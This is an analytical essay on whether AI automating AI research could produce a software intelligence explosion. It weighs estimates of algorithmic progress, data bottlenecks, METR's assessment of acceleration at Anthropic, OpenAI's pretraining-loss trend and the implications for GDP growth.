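A higher x is possible only if the results of small experiments predict the results of large ones. The history of language models suggests that such predictions are difficult, because the most important improvements looked much less impressive at small scale.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older type of network called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying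 their separate effects would have given a factor of 21.7, so the gains partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test still leaves the total gain below a factor of 100.

They then trained both types of network at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 as much to reach a better one. The advantage grows with scale, and at the size of 2023's training runs they estimate that the switch was worth a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. Everything else contributes only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. (The total of 6,930 that Tadepalli cites evidently comes from another version of the paper.)

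The figure of 352 is extrapolated from very small models. The study's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The result is sensitive to how the LSTM improves with size, though the two large changes still explain most of the gain when the estimated difference in scaling is 25 percent higher or lower. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models.

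Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for a software explosion. Standard models take AI capability C to be algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms now help only as long as the training run is large enough to make use of them.

| A | T | C in the standard model | C if algorithms need scale |
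|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made algorithms ten times better on the same chips, but capability hasn't changed because it can never exceed T² while T is fixed. Once the company has ten times as much computing power, it has enough to use the better algorithms, and capability rises a hundredfold.

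Past data could also be very misleading if the world works like this. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as C/T, the part of progress that computing power doesn't explain. If A is already higher than T, then C/T equals T. Measured efficiency would triple whenever training compute tripled, even if nobody had invented anything new, and would stop growing when training compute stopped growing.

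*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for existing estimates of r. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, for example, would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's final figure of 1.2 already includes a large reduction because hardware would stop reaching new scales, so halving it too would probably count some of the effect twice.

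Cunningham and colleagues offer a good reply to their own example: researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Companies that expect to have ten times as many chips in a couple of years have little reason to search for methods that suit small training runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for such methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. Economists call this kind of shift in research directed technical change.

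Training time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell roughly thirtyfold, which gives this reply some support. Some of that came from using the chips better and from tricks that suit one small model, so it doesn't show that a laboratory could repeatedly improve its best model on the same chips. But it suggests that the factor of 2.6 understates what researchers can find when they aim for gains at small scale.

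### Data as a separate limit

Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He objects to forecasters who divide AI progress into computing power and "algorithmic progress", because the second category contains everything that computing power doesn't explain, including better training data. He accepts that algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, as reinforcement learning started to work and large companies adopted bigger changes to their architectures. But the success of reinforcement learning also depended partly on data, since models first had to be good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

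An experiment has since supported Millidge's claim for small models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, September 2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, trained each combination from scratch and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In the largest runs, newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period. That is much less than 12 times 3.7 (about 44), so these gains overlap too.

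The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of data for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. A test on small models also can't measure the benefit of the many design changes that were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

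If data did drive much of past progress, it matters where more data would come from. Most of the datasets in the experiment are different selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to the gains from choosing better within a fixed collection. Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful, noting that improving a dataset mostly means trying a change, training a model and checking the result, which is the kind of work AI researchers could do well. That would make data less scarce, but the experiments would require more chips.

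AI can also make new training tasks. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems, attempt them and keep the answers that pass a check, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Developers also build environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson argues that AI could use such tasks to develop a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. People show that such a method is possible, since a teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

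Others interviewed for the same article are less optimistic. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, says that much of what AI researchers know isn't written down, such as how to coordinate dozens of projects or run an enormous computing cluster. Recording experts at work would take months, and the first attempt probably wouldn't succeed. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading developers, says the work depends on a few human experts and warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you’ll just produce slop".

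Forethought agrees that limited data may significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also expects two difficulties once AI has matched human researchers. First, companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what skilled people know, but AI that is better than those people would have to produce better examples than any that exist. Second, when AI invents a new technique, there won't be millions of human-written tutorials and programs to learn it from. Models still need far more examples than people do, so AI might understand its own inventions less well than existing methods.

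Forethought thinks these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose three successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop. If each took 50 percent longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

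The argument depends on the handicap staying the same. If good data became 50 percent harder to produce with each generation, the three steps would take 18, 20 and 23 months, so progress would slow down. Forethought gives a reason to expect a constant handicap but doesn't measure it. Producing data also takes computing power, about 20 percent of what companies have, according to some guesses reported by Transformer. If the stock of chips is fixed, an AI that has to think longer to write better examples leaves less computing power for experiments, so the shortage of data becomes partly a shortage of computing power.

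### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and that experiments are now more useful. They suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. Random assignment would avoid a basic weakness of the historical data, in which companies with more chips also tend to have more staff, more money and larger models.

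Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour. The change would have to be large, because under the assumptions of the earlier table, doubling a team's labour on the same chips raises its output by 38 percent if σ is 0.7 and by 47 percent if σ is 2.58, and a small trial could easily miss that difference. Ten times as much labour raises output 2.4-fold and 4.6-fold respectively. Few companies would hire ten times as many researchers for a test, but they could run ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour because it would be cheaper. The agents would have to run on chips from outside the experimental budget, or they would take chips away from the experiments.

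Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such trials among the data they wanted companies to provide. METR's NanoGPT experiment can't show whether more agents could make up for fewer chips, because each agent's budget covers both running the agent and renting chips for its tests.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from data. Two studies, one by Gundlach and colleagues and one by Patel and Han, have begun to answer these questions with small models. The next step would be to repeat both studies with increasingly large models, and to test whether researchers limited to small runs can find improvements that still help in a leading company's largest run. Very few organisations have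 enough chips for that test.

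## Is AI progress already speeding up because of AI?

Companies have not yet run those experiments, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI showed outsiders figures on how fast their models were improving. Faster progress would not prove that AI was responsible, because a company also speeds up when it buys more chips, hires more researchers or adopts a training method that people invented. There is fairly good public evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but most of the evidence that AI caused it is secret.

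### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

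Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose which of its conclusions relied on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

The main public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is also "around twice", but it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

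The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis, and METR's alternatives give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The shape of the change is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways. The recent trend on the chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. But the data also fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The table uses round numbers to show why this matters for a forecast.

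| What happened | Points gained after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rose to 29 points a year | 29 | 58 | 87 |
| A jump of 5 points, then 24 points a year | 29 | 53 | 77 |
| A jump of 14 points, then the old 15 a year | 29 | 44 | 59 |

All three paths look the same after a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the bottom row is the least likely because the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule it out. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

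Few people had predicted such a large speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's progress on tasks with clear answers has probably become substantially faster, though a factor of 1.5 would fit the evidence about as well as a factor of 2.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this substantially uncertain. The main estimate is that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, AI would add only about 0.3.

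METR reached the 80 percent figure partly by elimination. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the figure applies to the present, not the whole year. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the rest to AI are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

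Anthropic's researchers do not all agree about the cause. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 of them, of whom two mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it was not AI. But steady growth in staff produces only steady progress, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the company began to hire faster or to hire much better people.

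A more serious rival explanation, from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents for that acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

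Data from Epoch AI support the first part of this argument. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A new training method can evidently double the rate of progress without AI doing any of the research.

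METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, since a company can shift computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing how fast the total grows. METR saw data on the computing power used at each stage, so it could check for such a shift, but readers of the public version cannot. The two explanations also predict different speeds. Anthropic should continue at about twice its old speed if reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, but should keep accelerating if AI is doing more and more of the research.

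### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

The question of cause has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to it. Cotra summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
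- The change is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so the benchmark data alone are not enough to tell whether the threshold has been met. The second condition, however, requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

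Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). An unpublished version, which METR read, was less firm and put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

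METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Measurements of the speedup are so uncertain that months can pass before anyone can tell whether a company has reached a factor of two.

### OpenAI's falling loss

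OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits for such measures as part of a shared approach to safety.

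*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss on this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", and the reported loss is the average over many such predictions. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39 and one of 50 percent gives 0.69, so a lower loss is better.

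*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by 17 percent.

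The factor of seven is so large partly because the old rate was so low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Loss reflected almost none of that improvement, so the factor of seven doesn't show that capability is now rising seven times as fast.

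The break also has a good explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the delayed research and then used its spare computing power for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw does not claim that this is definitely true but considers it the leading hypothesis.

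The size of the fall fits this explanation. According to the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 from GPT-3.5 to the break and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. Spread evenly over the four years, the same progress would have lowered loss by about 0.05 a year. Delay alone could have turned that steady decline into a long flat stretch and a sudden drop. If delay is the cause, the drop should end once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements, whereas a fall driven by AI systems doing research could continue.

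Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help a lot, because a larger training run lowers loss without any new ideas. If models in 2026 reached a much lower loss with the same training compute, better methods would have to be responsible, but people, rather than AI, could still have invented them.

The measurements may also be misleading. Toby Ord fears that the bend is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to testing on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. Correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and the factor of seven smaller, but it could not remove a bend in 2026, because the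 tokenizer changed two years earlier.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists further problems that Pachocki himself raised. One is that nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. Equal drops in loss may therefore bring unequal gains in ability.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies use different tokenizers and test data, so their loss levels are hard to compare, but the timing of any bend is still informative. OpenAI's two-year delay in pretraining would not explain a bend at Anthropic at the same time. Like OpenAI's curve, Anthropic's plots loss against time, so it does not separate better methods from larger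 training runs. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it does not measure anything models learn from reinforcement learning.

If OpenAI's base models have improved so abruptly, the trend in their capability index scores might be expected to steepen too, but it has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR proposed on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use the additional text they can write while working on a problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

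A smaller gain from reasoning could hide an improvement in pretraining. Suppose an older model solves 40 percent of a test when it has to answer at once and 70 percent when it can reason at length. A newer model, with better pretraining, solves 50 percent at once but gains only 20 points from reasoning. Both models end up at 70 percent, although the newer one has a lower loss. If this is what happened, better pretraining has not yet produced a matching gain in useful work, but it might once OpenAI's later training makes better use of it.

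### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

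A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He used the term in the weak sense, meaning AI that helps build its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's remark does not necessarily contradict the October figures. Even steady progress requires growing research effort, and AI could have supplied much of that growth, preventing a slowdown without causing an acceleration. Progress may also have sped up after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have overstated AI's role in an interview. He gave no measurement, so the October report remains the better evidence on speed. It shows that a leading company can automate most of its coding without a visible change in the pace of progress.

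### What a doubling of speed implies

Cotra reasons that if AI has really doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made researchers there far more than twice as productive.

1. Capability depends on better algorithms and on training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. Doubling total growth while compute grows as before requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for other causes and uses a range of two to three.
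2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not sped up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries faster. After several months, researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace, so Cotra puts today's gain at around tenfold.

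Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, which agrees surprisingly well with this estimate. Both numbers are uncertain. The second step of the estimate is very sensitive to labour's share of research inputs. If that share is a third, as the salary figures cited earlier suggest, the square becomes a cube and the range rises to 8- to 27-fold. The larger the gain AI would have to provide, the more plausible other explanations, such as reinforcement learning, become.

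Cotra's third step means that a single improvement in research productivity cannot keep progress at double speed. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, and AI then raises research effort once, by enough to double the rate of progress. With Davidson and Houlden's central values (λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25), the idea production function puts progress at 1.6 times the old rate after one year and 1.4 times after two. With β at 1, progress falls to 1.2 times the old rate within a year.

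For AI progress to stay at double its old speed, research effort has to grow at twice its old exponential rate. If people and chips used to triple research effort every year, it now has to grow ninefold a year, with AI providing the additional factor of three. So if AI caused the doubling in speed and the doubling lasts, that is good evidence that AI's contribution keeps growing.

Even a lasting doubling of the pace can come from a loop too weak to sustain itself. If the loop's strength x is below one, it eventually multiplies the pace that growth in people and chips would produce on its own by 1/(1 − x), as in Davidson and colleagues' model of the whole economy. The table applies this formula to METR's figures, on the generous assumption that AI caused all of the speed-up.

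| Speed-up | Strength of the loop, if the pace has settled |
|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 0.29 |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 0.33 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.47 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 0.64 |

The main estimate is close to the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from a staff survey, and both are below the threshold of one. But the main estimate is valid only if the pace has settled. The loop could be stronger, even above one, if the pace is still rising, or weaker if the last year was a burst caused by engineers adopting coding agents all at once.

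In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) examines the loop link by link. He finds that the first link, from AI capability to research labour, is much stronger than he had expected. He changes his view of the next link, from labour to total research effort, only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour clearly helps, but computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR's data also did not test what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Progress might then slow sharply if many algorithms need ever larger training runs.

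Davidson also responds to those who doubt that AI is responsible. If progress sped up without much more research effort, then a given amount of effort must be producing more progress than before, which strengthens the last link in the loop. This doesn't follow if other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also grew faster. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

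### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra goes further. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, with better models helping researchers produce the next models even sooner, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that AI will help researchers more over time, and she considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

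The forecast depends on how quickly the speed-up compounds, which we can't tell from the AECI data. Suppose progress now runs at twice the old pace. The next table shows what happens if the pace doubles again each time AI advances by a given amount, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| The pace doubles again after | Progress in the next 12 months | When the equation reaches infinity |
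|---|---|---|
| It never does | 2 years' worth | Never |
| 4 years' worth of progress | 2.5 years' worth | After about 35 months |
| 2 years' worth | 3.4 years' worth | After about 17 months |
| 1 year's worth | Unlimited | After about 9 months |

Only the bottom row leads to runaway progress within a year. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress while its pace roughly doubled, which is closest to the third row, but one doubling is not enough to establish a pattern. The third row gives 3.4 years of progress in one year. Whether that is enough for superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is, and an index of benchmark scores has no defined level for it.

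According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This somewhat supports Cotra, though METR was not confident in this finding and Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Data on automation suggest a somewhat later date. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year.

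Training time is another obstacle. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so only three or four can be run in sequence each year. AI researchers can improve reinforcement learning and the software around a model in the meantime, and they may find ways to shorten the runs. If the runs stay this long, each new generation has to bring a very large gain for Cotra's extrapolation to come true.

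## Would a leap in AI capability raise GDP as fast?

Cotra's extrapolation, like the METR assessment behind it, concerns benchmark scores and AI research. Most of the economy consists of other work, so a forecast of explosive growth also depends on how much AI capability raises economic output. That effect could be small even if AI research kept accelerating.

### Skills that speed up research and skills that people pay for

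Most of the models use a single number for AI capability, but Cunningham and colleagues split it in two. Narrow capability is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to produce things of economic value. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on it alone.

Whether broad capability speeds up too depends on its pass-through, the percentage it gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. If the pass-through stays constant, broad capability accelerates along with the algorithms. If it falls, the condition for broad capability to accelerate is

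strength of the research loops + percentage change in the pass-through per 1 percent of efficiency > 1

The second term is negative when the pass-through is falling. Suppose, for example, that the research loops have a combined strength of 1.2, so algorithms keep accelerating. Suppose also that some other input is missing, such as data on how people do their jobs, so broad capability is A/(1 + A/100) and can never exceed 100.

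| Algorithmic efficiency A | Broad capability | Pass-through | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Growth in broad capability speeds up until algorithms are 25 times as efficient, then slows down. The last hundredfold gain in efficiency would look impressive inside an AI company, but it only doubles the value of the company's models to everyone else.

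Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Larger training runs might be enough for AI to overtake people at improving algorithms, but not at jobs for which there is less data. They admit that this division is too sharp, since a narrow acceleration would probably also cover much of mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and progress there could eventually spill over into other work.

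They argue that the pass-through has been roughly constant so far, but they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmarks. The two models that tied on that index in November scored 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own office work, so a steady link from algorithms to benchmark scores is weak evidence of a steady link to paid work.

### How GDP counts a product that gets cheap

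Even broad AI capability may add less to GDP than its usefulness suggests, because GDP values goods at the prices people pay. Real GDP growth, which excludes inflation, is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by its share of spending. When a product's price collapses, its share of spending can also fall, so further growth in its quantity adds less to GDP.

Suppose legal advice accounts for 2 percent of spending, and AI makes it steadily cheaper. The table shows how much the extra advice adds to real GDP in total if statisticians keep updating the weights.

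| Spending on the service | People use 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time use doubles | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Stays at 2 percent of the total | 4.7% | 14.8% | Unlimited |

The top row has the same ceiling that Jones and Tonetti found for infinitely productive software when σ is 0.5. After the first tenfold increase in legal advice, further increases add almost nothing to GDP.

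Past consumer spending looks much more like the bottom row. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared price changes with spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six categories related to information technology, including internet services and telephones, gained share as a group while their prices fell. AI services could do the same for a long time, though the statistical evidence for those six was inconsistent.

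A service no longer adds to GDP once its price falls to zero. In a conversation with Epoch AI, Luis Garicano imagined AI giving everyone free medical and legal services. People would gain a huge consumer surplus, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. Garicano treated the effect on GDP as a separate question, which depends on whether the displaced doctors and lawyers find other productive work. GDP also largely excludes what people do for themselves at home with AI.

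The answer also depends heavily on how statisticians adjust for quality. The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate that the AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. Revenue grew far more slowly because the price of any given level of capability fell almost as fast as output rose. Although $250 billion is less than 1 percent of the American economy, output that grows 27-fold in a year would add about 3 points to growth. Official growth figures show no such jump. The adjustment may also be too large, since 27 times as many answers of a given quality are probably not worth 27 times as much to users.

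According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts enormous spending on infrastructure, while understating the wider gains in productivity. Companies often record the cost of training a model as a current expense, so it doesn't count as investment the way a new factory would. A forecast of explosive GDP growth could therefore fail even if people's lives improved very quickly, so anyone forecasting explosive growth should say which of the two they mean.

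### How much richer in 15 years?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, and Moll has bet money against growth of 15 percent.

They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. The last column below adds a case in which growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years.

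| Output after 15 years | Yearly growth | Output after 30 years at that rate | Growth needed in years 6 to 15 after a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.7% | 4 times | 6.1% |
| 10 times today's | 16.6% | 100 times | 24.7% |

This is a useful check on casual mentions of 15 percent growth, but it isn't evidence against such growth, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from living in economies that grow by about 2 percent. The evidence has to come from examining what would speed up growth or hold it back.

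### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas readily agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour. They argue that such models rest on five assumptions, all of which must hold for growth to reach double digits:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
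4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

People who expect explosive growth can answer that partial automation would be enough. Potlogea and Ho report that in Epoch AI's GATE model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, though exceeding 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants, whom an economy can absorb once it has built enough equipment for them. Moll and Imas reject the comparison between AI and a sudden influx of workers.

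The GATE result shows how much automation would be enough, but the speed comes from the model's assumptions about investment and AI progress. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI for only 4.1 percent of work hours in late 2024 and 5.7 percent in mid-2025, mostly for separate tasks rather than whole jobs. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so those figures are a poor guide to how fast companies will adopt agents.

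Moll and Imas discuss messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", for which buyers want a human provider. If spending moves towards these, the Baumol effect limits growth.

The best reply is an unusual case in Trammell and Korinek's review. Suppose machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods still need human labour, and workers always receive two thirds of the income from making them. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by about 9 percent. If a fifth of spending goes to investment, GDP grows by about 13 percent, even though people still do much of the work of producing consumer goods.

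The result depends on σ being exactly one in the production of consumer goods. If σ is lower, consumption eventually grows only as fast as human work improves. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the case of σ = 1 aside, but it shows that demand for human services doesn't by itself rule out double-digit growth. Similarly, people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, and this hasn't stopped the rest of the economy from growing.

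Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) warns in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink, and AI innovation might no longer earn enough to cover its costs.

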